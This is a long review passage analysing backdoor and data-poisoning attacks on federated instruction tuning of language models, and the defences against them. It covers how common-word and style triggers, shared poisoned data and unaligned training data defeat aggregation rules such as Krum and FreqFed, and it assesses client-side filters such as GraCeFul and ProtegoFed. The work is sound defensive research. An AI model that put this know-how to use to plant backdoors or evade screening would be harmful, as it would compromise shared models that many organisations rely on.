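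Zhao, Hu and Liu claim that natural triggers exist in most public datasets. The support for this claim is a study of photographs. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched ImageNet and Open Images, two large public image collections, for everyday objects that often appear next to other objects. They wanted to help researchers study backdoors with physical triggers, such as a pair of sunglasses, without taking thousands of new photographs.

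Their method treats the collection as a network. Each type of object is a point, and the link between two points records how many images contain both objects. Objects with many strong links, such as jeans, wheels and chairs, are candidate triggers. For each candidate, the program picks other objects that often appear with it but seldom with each other. For jeans in Open Images, these include guitars, motorcycles and umbrellas.

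In the original data, a photograph of a guitar next to someone in jeans is correctly labelled "guitar". To make a backdoor, Wenger and colleagues changed the labels of images that contained the trigger, until the relabelled images made up 20% of the training data. Models trained on the altered Open Images data gave the attacker's label to about 68% of images with the trigger, compared with 0% for models trained without a backdoor. The study therefore found images that somebody could use to build a backdoor, but the data as published did not produce one.

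Moving from images to text adds another difficulty. An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list, and changing an example's label is enough to poison it. An instruction dataset contains free text, so a natural trigger would have to be a word, phrase or style that already occurs with a particular kind of unwanted response. The persona template that Hicke and Tomlinson found about 200,000 times in WildChat comes fairly close, since a model trained on it might associate the opening lines with a certain style of chat. But the template openly asks for that style, so the model would just be following instructions. Nobody has yet shown an instruction dataset with a natural trigger that leads to harmful output.

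There is better evidence that models can have backdoor-like weaknesses without any attack on their training data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) examined 56 normally trained models from the internet and found 315 such weaknesses. Existing scanners for inserted backdoors found at most 65. An attacker who finds one of these weaknesses can exploit it just like an inserted backdoor. However, the study examined finished models and doesn't estimate how much poison instruction datasets contain. The weaknesses it found also don't depend on honest clients passing on bad data.

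In the federated experiments, "natural" means only that the trigger is a common word. Zhao, Hu and Liu chose "Firstly" and built the poisoned examples around it. Their results show that a common word works as well as a strange string, but not that backdoors arise by accident. The finding matters because Wenger and colleagues found that natural-looking triggers in images got past all four defences they tested.

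The scenario is still realistic, since an attacker could probably add a few thousand examples to an open dataset. But calling honest clients the main danger requires comparing them with malicious clients, and these experiments include none. A malicious client could choose a poison ratio far above 10% and also distort its update, so the attack's failure with one affected client out of ten is weak evidence of what one malicious client could do. The comparison depends on how often each danger occurs, which nobody has measured for federated instruction tuning. Both are probably rare in a closed group of hospitals that use only their own notes. In a group of companies that all fine-tune on the same popular chat logs, honest clients seem the more likely route, because one successful attack on the logs would reach every company.

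### Harm from ordinary bad data

Honest clients can also damage the shared model with data that contains no trigger and did not come from an attacker. In *Investigating Social Bias Propagation in Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (AAAI-26), Zhao, Fang and colleagues studied clients whose examples contain stereotypes about race, gender, religion and similar traits. They simulated three clients over five rounds. Clean clients had general instructions with answers by GPT-4, and biased clients had the stereotyped responses from BiasDPO, a dataset that pairs biased answers with better ones.

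One of the two tests, CrowS-Pairs, uses pairs of sentences in which one sentence expresses a stereotype. It counts how often the model assigns that sentence a higher probability than the other, which an unbiased model would do 50% of the time. The scores below, all for FedAvg, are average distances from 50, so a higher score means more bias.

| Model | Before training | Three clean clients | One biased client of three | Three biased clients |
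| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 3 | 19.72 | 18.24 | 21.06 | 20.29 |
| Mistral | 18.91 | 17.75 | 19.79 | 18.87 |
| Phi 3 | 17.04 | 16.67 | 18.82 | 17.51 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 15.46 | 14.35 | 17.52 | 17.31 |

The effect is real but small compared with that of a backdoor. One biased client out of three raised the score by two to just over three points compared with clean training, and the models were already more than 15 points from neutral before the clients trained them. The choice of averaging rule can matter as much as the data. With only clean clients, Phi 3 scored 13.12 under FedAdam, a variant in which the server adjusts its step size during training, and 16.67 under FedAvg.

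Oddly, one biased client did more damage than three for all four models. Zhao, Fang and colleagues suggest that the model has trouble reconciling conflicting examples. That is possible, but they report averages of three runs without showing how much the runs varied, and most of the differences between one and three biased clients are about a point or less, so it would be unwise to conclude that adding biased clients reduces the damage. Still, the result makes it hard to infer the amount of harm from the amount of bad data, at least for this kind of harm.

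The study also compares concentrated and dispersed bad data at an equal dose, which the backdoor experiments do not. In some runs one client of three had only biased data, and in others a third of every client's data was biased. In the tables for FedAdam, the mixed arrangement had the lower bias score in all 16 comparisons, across four models, two tests and two proportions of biased data. This contradicts the claim by Zhao, Fang and colleagues that mixing raises bias scores by 5% to 7%. Their claim may hold for the other averaging rules, but it isn't sound evidence that dispersing bad data is generally more harmful.

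Bias of this kind is easier to deal with than a backdoor because the server knows what to test for. Zhao, Fang and colleagues propose having the server run two bias tests on each client's model and give less weight to clients with worse scores. This lowered the final bias scores in every case, by between about 0.8 and 2.6 points. Some of the improvement may be specific to these tests, since the server used part of the same material to set the weights.

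## The view that the server can screen clients' updates

The server can't read the clients' data, but it receives all their updates and can compare them before averaging. If nine hospitals send similar updates and a tenth sends a quite different one, the server can leave the tenth out. Researchers use the term robust aggregation for rules that discard or limit unusual updates.

A malicious client can't skip a check that runs on the server, as it could a filter on its own data. The clients' text stays with them, and the operator only has to change the server's software. The operator also doesn't need to know the trigger or the attacker's goal, because the rules detect differences between clients rather than a particular kind of harm. However, most of these rules were designed to stop malicious clients, and they assume that bad updates are rare and different from the rest.

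### How the rules work

Krum scores each update by its distance from its nearest neighbours. The operator first chooses f, the number of bad updates the rule should tolerate. If n clients send updates in a round, the score of update uᵢ is

score(i) = sum of ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates uⱼ that are closest to uᵢ

The server keeps the update with the lowest score and ignores the others. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates. Krum's mathematical guarantee requires at least 2f + 3 updates when f of them are bad, so tolerating one bad update requires at least five in total.

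Suppose that five clients train an adapter with two parameters and send these updates:

A = (1, 1), B = (1, 2), C = (2, 1), D = (2, 3), E = (3, 7)

Client E's poisoned examples raised the second parameter of its update by 5, from (3, 2) to (3, 7). With n = 5 and f = 1, each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. For A these are B and C, both at a squared distance of 1, so A scores 2. B and C score 3 each, and D scores 6. E's nearest neighbours are D, at a squared distance of 1 + 16 = 17, and B, at 4 + 25 = 29, so E scores 46. The server keeps A's update, which has the lowest score and does not contain the backdoor.

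The median rule takes the middle value of each parameter across clients. The trimmed mean drops a set number of the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest.

FreqFed compares broad patterns instead of single values. According to *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a competing method, the server treats each client's weights as a signal and splits it into slow and fast variation. It keeps the slow part, groups the clients by similarity, and averages only the largest group. In FoundationFL, the server creates synthetic updates and applies a rule such as the median to the real and synthetic updates together.

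### What happens when every client has the same poison

Now suppose that all five clients have the poisoned examples, and that each one's second parameter rises by 5:

A = (1, 6), B = (1, 7), C = (2, 6), D = (2, 8), E = (3, 7)

E's update is the same as before, but its score falls from 46 to 4. A shared shift b cancels out of every comparison, because

(uᵢ + b) − (uⱼ + b) = uᵢ − uⱼ

The scores are therefore the same as they would be without poison. A still wins with a score of 2, but its update now includes the full backdoor shift. The other rules do no better. The table gives the value each one produces for the second parameter.

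| Rule | No poison | Only E poisoned | All five poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 1.8 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| Krum | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Median | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Trimmed mean (dropping one value at each end) | 1.67 | 2 | 6.67 |

The rules can fail well before every client is affected. If C, D and E have the poison and A and B don't, Krum picks E, with a score of 4. The two clean clients get the worst scores, 27 for A and 18 for B, because they are now the outliers.

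Detection may also be harder than the example suggests, because a shift of 5 is large compared with the differences between the clean updates.

### Tests on honest clients with poisoned data

Zhao, Hu and Liu tested Krum, FreqFed and FoundationFL while varying how many of their honest clients had poisoned data. When fewer than half were affected, Krum and FreqFed kept the attack success rate close to zero but lowered average accuracy on ordinary questions by 1% to 2%. FoundationFL didn't help much, and attack success rose with the number of affected clients, as it did with no defence. All three methods failed once most clients were affected.

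This result is narrower than the paper's abstract, which calls existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat. Without a defence, four affected clients out of ten were enough for the attack to work, but Krum and FreqFed both prevented it, even though the affected clients were honest. Both rules depend on whether a client's update differs from those of a clean majority, regardless of the client's intentions.

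The result may be optimistic for real organisations, though, because the main experiments use IID data, which makes a common shift easier to spot.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on how many clients share a source of bad data. If four of ten companies add the same poisoned chat logs to their own records, Krum might well protect the shared model, but if seven do, it would tend to favour the poisoned updates. The server can't tell these cases apart, because in both it receives a larger and a smaller group of similar updates.

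The *ProtegoFed* experiment, with 10% poison at all 25 clients, is the worst case for these rules. Zhao and colleagues repeated it with Krum, median, trimmed mean, FreqFed and FoundationFL, in all 16 combinations of question set and trigger. The attack success rate was above 90% in 58 of the 80 results. In three of the combinations, the attack did not exceed 90% even without a defence. In the other 13, the rules left it above 90% in 55 of 65 results.

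The ten exceptions are rather uneven:

- FoundationFL accounts for three. It cut one attack from 94% to 15% and another from 95% to 56%, but the third only from 98% to just under 90%.
- The other seven involve a trigger based on style, in which the attacker rewrites text to sound like the Bible. On one set of questions, NQ, all five rules cut attack success from 99% to between 8% and 20%. On another, CoQA, the median and FoundationFL cut it to around 20%, but the other three rules left it above 99%.

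The arithmetic above doesn't predict these successes, since every client had the same share of poison. They also don't look reliable, because the same style trigger succeeded at least 92% of the time against all five rules on the other two sets of questions. Some of the rules seem to have made another attack, which used meaningless strings of letters, more effective. It succeeded 78% of the time without a defence, about 91% under the median and trimmed mean, and 94% under FreqFed.

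### Clients that train on unaligned data

A harmful update can also be hard to spot when most clients are clean. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) studied clients that train on unaligned data to make the shared model comply with harmful requests. The attack uses no trigger, and the malicious clients follow the ordinary training procedure and don't distort their updates.

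Ye and colleagues simulated federated instruction tuning of Llama-2-7B with seven honest clients and three malicious ones, each holding 500 examples. The honest clients had conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M or WildChat. The malicious clients had unsafe examples from BeaverTails, a publicly available safety dataset, or examples generated by a language model. The server sampled three clients in each of 100 rounds. The team measured safety by giving the trained model harmful requests and having MD-Judge, a language model trained for this purpose, decide whether each answer was safe.

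The paper's abstract reports that safety fell by up to 70% and that six existing defences recovered at most 4 percentage points. The detailed results differ somewhat from both figures. The largest drop was 55 points, from 66% to 11% of answers rated safe by MD-Judge. The best of the six defences in the main tests recovered about 5 points on this measure. On a cruder measure, which matches answers against fixed phrases, one defence recovered 15 points, from 31% to 46%, but the score without an attack was 79%. The existing defences therefore did slightly better than the abstract reports, but none came close to restoring the model's safety.

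Ye and colleagues attribute this to the similar behaviour that honest and malicious clients teach. An honest client mostly trains the model to answer questions directly and in detail, and a malicious client trains it to do the same with harmful questions. Both push the model towards compliance and away from refusal, so their updates look alike.

A separate run tested this with five datasets, three ordinary and two harmful, and two clients for each. When the ten updates were compared by direction at round 100, the malicious clients did not form a separate cluster. Krum gave zero weight to two of the honest clients.

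The main experiments were a hard test for these rules, however. When the server samples three clients out of ten and three of the ten are malicious, the chance that at least two of the sampled clients are malicious is

(3 × 7 + 1) / 120 ≈ 18%

Malicious clients were therefore in the majority in nearly a fifth of rounds, even though they made up only 30% of the group. Three updates are also too few for Krum's guarantee to cover even one malicious client. A server using these rules should probably collect updates from more clients in each round, which is easier with a few dozen organisations than with thousands of phones.

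Ye and colleagues studied malicious clients, but an honest client that unknowingly trained on the same examples would send the same update. An honest client is unlikely to have only unaligned data, but one that adds unfiltered chat logs could easily have some, and results without an attack suggest that this matters. Models trained on WildChat gave safe answers 43% of the time, compared with 66% for those trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M. The two collections differ in many other ways, so WildChat's toxic content may not be the reason.

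### Training a detector on past updates

Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about the same kind of attack. They found that a simple classifier, which they call a probe, can separate harmful updates from ordinary ones if it is trained on labelled examples of both.

Before the federated training starts, the operator simulates clients with ordinary and harmful data and records their updates. The probe uses only the LoRA B matrices in the model's first layer. It strings their changes together into one long list of numbers, x, scales the list to length 1, and calculates

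probability that the update is malicious = σ(a · x + c)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and a and c are values learned from the labelled updates.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that the updates look alike. For example, the updates (10, 10, 10, 1) and (10, 10, 10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 299/301, or about 0.99, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Any rule based on overall similarity would treat them as almost identical. But if past examples show that harmful updates have a negative fourth number, a classifier can separate them perfectly. Krum has no such examples, so it gives every number in an update the same weight.

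In the most effective version, each client trains a second adapter purely for the probe to examine, and this adapter never becomes part of the shared model. The server reduces a client's weight according to ρ, the share of its training steps that the probe flags:

weight factor = (1 − ρ)⁷

If the probe flags one step in ten, the client keeps 48% of its normal weight, and if it flags three in ten, about 8%. When the average factor in a round falls below 0.2, the server leaves the model unchanged for that round.

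Tao and colleagues used the same four datasets as Ye and colleagues and also sampled three of ten clients per round, but they used newer models. The table shows the percentage of answers from Llama-3.1-8B that MD-Judge rated safe when 30% of clients were malicious. The seven older rules include Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean.

| Honest data / harmful data | No attack | Attack, FedAvg | Attack, best older rule | Attack, probe |
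| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M / BeaverTails | 75.8 | 14.8 | 20.6 | 77.1 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M / generated | 75.8 | 12.3 | 15.4 | 79.0 |
| WildChat / BeaverTails | 53.9 | 7.9 | 7.7 | 51.4 |
| WildChat / generated | 52.7 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 51.4 |

The probe restored nearly all the lost safety, and it kept working as the proportion of malicious clients rose from 20% to 50%. At 50%, with BeaverTails and LMSYS-Chat-1M, 75% of answers were safe, compared with 8% under FedAvg. The probe's advantage over the older rules is that it scores each client separately, so it doesn't require most clients to be benign.

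But the probe has to be trained on examples of bad updates. Tao and colleagues trained and tested it on separate examples from the same four datasets, which is a fair test but a much easier one than detecting an unfamiliar kind of bad data. A probe trained to recognise BeaverTails may not detect a greeting attached to the word "marigold".

The method also needs the clients' adapters to start from the same random values as those used to train the probe, and each base model needs its own probe. As the shared model changes over the rounds, the probe becomes less accurate on ordinary updates. The second adapter avoids this problem because it doesn't change with the shared model, but it raised the client's memory use from about 21 GB to 41 GB in the experiments. This check also depends on the client's honesty, because a malicious client that knew about it could train the second adapter on clean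 data and the main one on harmful data.

That last weakness wouldn't matter with honest clients, so the method might suit them better than the malicious clients it was designed for. Tao and colleagues' experiments don't test this. Their malicious clients had entirely harmful data, whereas for an affected honest client the harmful share might be 5% or 10%. The probe might miss such a client, or it might flag a few steps and throw away most of the client's useful contribution. If it correctly flagged every client in a group that shared a bad source, the server would skip every round and never train the model.

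### Treating close agreement as a warning sign

Chen and colleagues propose FedGraph, which relies on almost the opposite assumption to Krum's: honest clients should send varied updates because their data differ, whereas malicious clients should send very similar ones because they share a goal. FedGraph therefore treats a small group of clients as suspicious if their updates are unusually similar.

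The server builds a network in which each client is a point, and links two clients if the cosine similarity of their updates is above 0.8. It then describes each client by three numbers: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to the other clients in the network. A clustering program groups clients with similar numbers, and the server gives zero weight to any client that doesn't fit into a group. With ten clients, a group must have at least six members.

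In one example from Chen and colleagues, four malicious clients are all linked to each other, while six honest clients have no links. The honest updates don't resemble each other, but these clients have identical positions in the network, so they form a group of six and the malicious clients become the outliers. Krum would have favoured the four malicious clients because their updates are close together.

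Chen and colleagues tested ten clients with non-IID data, up to four of them malicious. All ten took part in every round. Each malicious client poisoned half of its data and enlarged its updates by 20%. On one task, where the trigger makes the model respond with an insult, attacks on a Llama model succeeded 44% to 92% of the time under FedAvg, 53% to 94% under FreqFed and 0% under FedGraph. FedGraph identified 95.5% of malicious clients and wrongly rejected 2.3% of honest ones. FreqFed identified 23% and wrongly rejected 52%, so it was more than twice as likely to reject an honest client as a malicious one.

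This is hard to reconcile with Zhao, Hu and Liu's finding that FreqFed works when fewer than half the clients are affected. The difference in data is the most likely reason. If honest clients' updates vary a lot and those from four malicious clients are very similar, a program that looks for the main cluster can easily mistake the malicious group for it. The two studies also used different tasks, poison ratios and numbers of rounds, so the data may not be the whole explanation. Still, FreqFed's success with a clean majority now seems much weaker evidence that it would work for organisations whose data differ.

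FedGraph's own results also call for some caution. According to the abstract, it consistently cuts attack success to below 10%, but the detailed results include rates of 15% to 21% for several attacks. Rates were 29% to 50% on a task where the model labels the mood of a sentence, though there the model made the same mistake about as often without the trigger. The results on general quality are more worrying. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 353 with FedGraph and over 100,000 with the other methods. A working model of this size would normally score far below 353, so at least some of these models performed poorly for reasons that had little to do with the backdoor.

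The attackers in this study are malicious clients who make up less than half of the group, and the method is designed around that limit. If six of ten honest clients had the same poisoned data, the server could keep those six and treat the four clean clients as outliers. If all ten had it, there might be no outliers to remove. FedGraph could also reject clients whose updates are similar for an innocent reason, such as three children's hospitals in a group of ten that treat similar patients.

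### Secure aggregation

All of these methods require the server to examine each client's update separately. Secure aggregation is designed to prevent this, because updates can reveal information about the clients' data.

A common form of it uses random numbers that cancel out. Suppose that three clients want the server to learn the total of their updates, 5, 3 and 4, but not the individual values. Each pair privately agrees on a random number, which one client adds and the other subtracts. A and B agree on 20, A and C on 7, and B and C on 11:

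- A sends 5 + 20 + 7 = 32
- B sends 3 − 20 + 11 = −6
- C sends 4 − 7 − 11 = −14

The server adds these up and gets 12, the correct total. The separate messages reveal nothing useful. In practice, clients do this for every parameter, using random numbers large enough to hide the values completely. The protocol also has to handle clients that drop out halfway through.

The server can still calculate FedAvg, because an average needs only totals. It can't calculate the distances for Krum, sort values for the median, group clients for FreqFed or FedGraph, or apply a probe to one client. Tao and colleagues call their weighting rule "secure aggregation", but it is a different method that needs the individual updates. Operators who want both privacy from the server and screening by the server can respond to this conflict in several ways.

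The simplest way to let the server screen updates is to give up secure aggregation and trust the server. This may be acceptable to a few hospitals that have a contract with the operator and can audit it. It is much less attractive to members of the public, or to competing companies that joined the federation because they didn't want to show anyone their data.

The screening rule could also run somewhere the operator can't look, such as the trusted execution environment that Flower's guide recommends for Collective-1. The program inside could compare the updates, discard some and release only the average. Two servers run by separate organisations could do something similar if each held half of the encrypted information. Either arrangement keeps the screening rule, but the clients have to trust the hardware maker, or trust that the two organisations won't collude. The calculations also become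 slower, especially if they run on encrypted numbers.

Clients could instead attach a cryptographic proof that their hidden update obeys some limit, such as a maximum size. This stops a malicious client from multiplying its update by 100 to dominate the average, but it doesn't screen out an affected client, whose normal training produces an update of normal size.

The server could also split clients into small groups, use secure aggregation within each group, and compare the group totals. With 25 clients in groups of five, it would see five totals. But a bad client would be harder to notice because its update would be only one of five in its group's total, and rejecting the group would also discard four good clients' updates. If all 25 clients had the same poisoned data, the five totals would look as normal as the 25 individual updates did.

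Adding random noise doesn't require comparing clients, so it is compatible with secure aggregation. Chen and colleagues tried a standard version, which limits the size of each update and then adds noise. It reduced the success rate of all five attacks to zero, but the model began to produce gibberish. A gentler version left success rates between 47% and 87%.

Hiding updates also puts clients' own privacy at risk. Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) report in *Loss Landscape Poisoning* that one malicious client can make the shared model reveal secrets from honest clients' data. In language models, the attack recovered up to 100% of the targeted secrets.

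The remaining option is to leave the updates hidden and have each client check its own examples locally before training. Clients can read the text, which gives them far more information than a list of parameter changes would.

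## The view that clients should filter their own examples

Only the client can read its training text, so only the client can remove a bad example and keep the good ones. Recognising a bad example is hard because a client may have only a few hundred examples to compare, and it usually doesn't know what an attacker wants the model to do. Researchers have built different filters for answers that don't fit the question, answers that are harmful, and answers that teach a backdoor.

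### Filtering for quality

Du, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *FedDQC*, score each example by how much the instruction helps the model predict the response. They call this instruction-response alignment. For an instruction x and a response y, it is

score = (loss on y without x) − (loss on y given x) = log p(y | x) − log p(y)

Suppose an example pairs the question "How often should I water tomatoes?" with the answer "Every morning", and each word of the answer is one token. Without the question, the model gives "Every" a probability of 0.01 and "morning" 0.05. With the question, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.5. The answer is then 200 times as likely with the question as without it, and the score is the natural logarithm of 200, or 5.3. If someone attaches the same answer to "What is the capital of Peru?", the probability of "Every" might fall to 0.005 while "morning" stays at 0.05. The score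 is then the natural logarithm of one half, or −0.7.

Clients discard examples that score below a shared threshold. They then train on the highest-scoring remaining examples, score the rest again with the improved model, and repeat. Three stages worked best in a medical test. Du and colleagues argue that the model first learns the basics from easy examples and later becomes better at telling difficult examples from bad ones.

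The experiments used Llama-2-7B and five clients with 8,000 examples in total. In the main experiments, half of the data was corrupted by swapping answers between questions. The results below are for IID data.

| Task | Clean data, FedAvg | Half swapped, FedAvg | Half swapped, FedDQC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PubMedQA (medicine), accuracy | 75.0% | 68.1% | 75.1% |
| AQUA-RAT (algebra), accuracy | 29.9% | 20.5% | 29.0% |
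| FiQA (finance), wins against the model trained on clean data | – | 26.6% | 72.1% |

Filtering accounts for only part of the improvement. On PubMedQA, filtering alone raised accuracy from 68.1% to 72.5%, and training on the best examples first added the rest. Scoring the examples took about 1% of the training time.

The method also seems to help with real conversations, though less. When Du and colleagues used it to select 70% of the data in Fed-WildChat, the model's score on MT-Bench, a chat test graded out of 10, rose from 4.48 to 4.78. Two of the four other selection methods scored slightly worse than training on all the data, so filtering poorly can be worse than not filtering.

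The bad data in these experiments consisted of swapped answers and, in some additional tests, text with missing, replaced or noisy words. None of it contained a backdoor. A fluent poisoned answer is a different problem because it fits its question. Suppose the answer to a question about watering marigolds is "Every morning. Happy Tuesday!" Before training, the greeting is equally surprising with or without the question, so it doesn't change the score. The example scores about 5.3, just like the clean version.

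Re-scoring could make the filter favor poisoned examples. Once the model has begun to learn the backdoor, it gives the greeting a higher probability after a question about marigolds. If that probability is 0.9 with the question and 0.1 without it, the greeting adds the logarithm of 9, or 2.2, and the total rises to 7.5. The filter would then rank the remaining poisoned examples above equally good clean ones, and the model would train on them sooner. Unaligned data would probably pass too, since a detailed answer to a harmful question closely matches the question.

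### Filtering for harmful content

A safety classifier on the client's own device is a more direct way to find unaligned data. In *FedDetox*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) study clients that don't realise their chat logs or downloads contain harmful material. Large safety classifiers are too big for phones, so the team trained MobileBERT, which has only 25 million parameters, to imitate Llama Guard 3, which has eight billion. The server sends the small classifier to the clients before training.

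The experiments used preference training, a method related to instruction tuning in which each example has a preferred and a rejected response. When the classifier flags an instruction, the client keeps the example but makes a refusal the preferred response and the harmful answer the rejected one, so the unaligned example is used to train the model to respond safely.

Ten clients trained a small Qwen model on about 16,000 examples, of which 40% were harmful. Before this training, the model complied with 10.8% of the plainly harmful requests in a standard test. It complied with 30.8% after training without a filter and 14.0% after training with the filter. Simply discarding the flagged examples lowered compliance much less, to 25.6%.

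Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model needs to be trained on refusals, not just kept from training on harmful answers. That is plausible, but the result from discarding flagged examples has other possible causes. The classifier may have missed many harmful examples, or training on the ordinary examples may itself have weakened the model's tendency to refuse. Replacing flagged examples would help in either case, because it adds thousands of refusals to the data. The filtered model didn't become noticeably more reluctant to answer innocent questions. It complied with 94.4% of safe prompts, compared with 92.8% before training.

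The classifier checks only the instruction, so it can't detect a false answer to a harmless question. This may be why truthfulness recovered only partly. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the model scored 45.8% after training on clean data, 33.9% after training on the mixed data and 38.9% with the filter. The classifier would also pass an example with a question about marigolds, whatever greeting followed the answer.

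### Earlier filters for backdoors

The oldest of the backdoor filters in these comparisons, ONION, looks for words that don't belong in a sentence. A small language model, usually GPT-2, calculates the perplexity of the full text and then of the text with each word left out in turn. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) gives the suspicion score for word i as

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

where p₀ is the perplexity of the full text and pᵢ is the perplexity without that word. If "How often should I water my cf roses?" has a perplexity of 300, and removing "cf" lowers it to 80, then "cf" scores 220 and ONION deletes it. Removing "marigold" from an ordinary gardening question would probably make the sentence less natural, so that trigger would survive.

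*Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) explains how ONION works by describing the effect of a single meaningless word. ONION works poorly against other triggers. According to *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), two attacks on a news classification task still succeeded at least 98% of the time after ONION had cleaned the text.

CUBE trains a model on the suspect data, records the model's last-layer activations for each example, and looks for clusters in them. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, tested CUBE on pooled data in which 10% of examples were poisoned. Its recall, the share of poisoned examples that a filter finds, was 100% on every set of questions, but its precision, the share of removed examples that were poisoned, was low. On FreebaseQA, the scores imply that CUBE removed about 310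 clean examples for every 100 poisoned ones.

Wu and colleagues' own method, GraCeFul, uses gradients. An example's gradient is a list of numbers showing how the loss on that example would change with a slight change in each of the model's parameters. Training adjusts the model according to these numbers, so two examples that teach the same rule may have similar gradients even if their wording differs. GraCeFul calculates and compresses a gradient for every example, uses the compressed gradients to divide the examples into two clusters, and discards the smaller cluster.

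On pooled data, GraCeFul reduced the attack success rate to zero in all 12 combinations of four question sets and three attacks. Recall was above 98% on three of the question sets and 87% to 89% on WebQA. In one timing test, GraCeFul took 40 minutes, compared with 114 for CUBE and 252 for training without a defence. But it needs a lot of memory, because it uses each example's gradient for the layer that turns the model's internal state into words, and each gradient has about 131 million values.

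### How ProtegoFed works

ProtegoFed adapts this idea to clients that have too few examples to find reliable clusters by themselves. In the design by Zhao and colleagues, it runs once, before the first round of training:

1. Each client calculates the gradient of every example for one B matrix in the last layer's LoRA adapter. This gives 16,384 numbers per example. The client doesn't change the model yet.
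2. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the numbers as a mixture of slow and fast waves.
3. It reduces each example to two numbers with UMAP, a program that draws a flat map on which similar examples are close together.
4. It looks for clusters on the map using two different programs, and keeps the clearer result.
5. It averages the transformed gradients of the examples in its largest cluster. It sends this average, the centroid, to the server.
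6. The server clusters the centroids from all the clients, averages the largest group, and sends the resulting global centroid back.
7. Each client adds the global centroid to its data as if it were another example, and repeats steps 3 and 4. It trains only on the cluster that contains the global centroid.

To compare the two results in step 4, the client uses the silhouette score. For an example whose average distance is a to the rest of its own cluster and b to the nearest other cluster, this is

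(b − a) / max(a, b)

With a = 1 and b = 4, the score is 0.75, which indicates clear separation. If one program's average score is below 0.2 and the other's is below 0.4, the client treats the clusters as not real and all its examples as clean. This check is needed because a program set to find two clusters will always find two, even if every example is clean.

Steps 5 to 7 help a client with an unusually bad batch of data. If 140 of a client's 200 examples are poisoned, its largest cluster is the poisoned one, and keeping that cluster would mean training on poisoned data. But if most other clients have mainly clean data, the global centroid is close to this client's 60 clean examples, and the client keeps those instead.

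### Do the waves matter?

The use of the cosine transform is based on a theory about how models learn backdoors. Ordinary training requires different answers to different questions, whereas a backdoor requires only one output. Earlier research by Wu and others found that models learn this simpler relationship faster, and that it is concentrated at "low frequencies", meaning patterns that change slowly. Wu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues therefore expect the gradients of poisoned examples to stand out after the cosine transform, which separates slow patterns from fast ones.

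For a list of four numbers, the transform works like this:

| Original numbers | After the transform |
| --- | --- |
| 5, 5, 1, 1 | 6, 3.70, 0, −1.53 |
| 5, 1, 5, 1 | 6, 1.53, 0, 3.70 |

The first transformed value is proportional to the average, and later values represent faster waves. The slowly changing list has more weight near the front, and the alternating list has more at the end.

However, this version of the transform is a rotation, so it doesn't change the distance or cosine similarity between two lists. The squared distance between the original lists is 0 + 16 + 16 + 0 = 32, and it is still 32 after the transform. The transform does affect GraCeFul's results, because GraCeFul keeps only the slowest 1/64 of the values. ProtegoFed, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, keeps all of them, so it should find essentially the same clusters without the transform unless the software drops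 some values.

The earlier research also concerned something different, namely how a model's output varies with its input, whereas the filters look for waves across the positions in a table of gradients. The order of those positions is largely arbitrary, so the theory may not apply to them. ProtegoFed can still work well without this theory, but that would mean poisoned examples can be identified from the gradients themselves.

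Recall on WebQA depended on which matrix was used. It was 100% with the last layer's B matrix, 28% with the first layer's B matrix, and 37% with the last layer's A matrix. For that A matrix, the scores imply a precision of about 8%, no better than picking examples at random when 10% are poisoned. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the random starting values in A. A simpler explanation is that B is zero before training. The adapter adds BAx to the layer's output, so when B is zero, a small change to A has no effect on the output. Every example's gradient for A is therefore zero, and clustering can't separate the poisoned examples from the rest.

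### How well it worked

The main tests used the same 16 combinations of question set and trigger in which robust aggregation had mostly failed. The triggers were meaningless strings of letters, a sentence about watching a film, words split between two parts of the prompt, and a biblical writing style. For most question sets, each of the 25 clients had 200 examples, of which 20 were poisoned. ProtegoFed reduced the attack success rate to zero in every combination. It found all the poisoned examples in 14 combinations, 99.4% of them in another, and 92% with the split trigger on WebQA.

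The table shows the range of attack success rates across the four triggers when each client used one of the filters.

| Question set | No filter | ONION | CUBE | GraCeFul | ProtegoFed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebQA | 21–98% | 94–97% | 17–98% | 30–80% | 0% |
| FreebaseQA | 48–100% | 53–100% | 56–99% | 0% | 0% |
| CoQA | 97–100% | 54–99% | 97–100% | 1–94% | 0% |
| NQ | 99–100% | 17–99% | 98–99% | 1–20% | 0% |

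CUBE found all the poison in pooled data but none of it when clients filtered their own. It has to train a model on each client's data before it can look for clusters, and 200 examples are apparently too few. ONION missed all the meaningless strings used as triggers, probably because each string had several pieces and removing one left the text just as odd. It flagged most of the biblical examples, but deleting a few words doesn't change their style. It also deleted so many important words that accuracy on WebQA fell from about 46% to 10%.

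GraCeFul was much more effective than the paper's general claim that existing defences are ineffective would suggest. Each client ran it without help from the server, yet the attack success rate was below 6% in half of the combinations and zero for every trigger on FreebaseQA. ProtegoFed did better on FreebaseQA because it discarded fewer clean examples, which left accuracy about one to five points higher. The case for sharing centroids therefore depends on results from the other three question sets and from clients with more poisoned examples.

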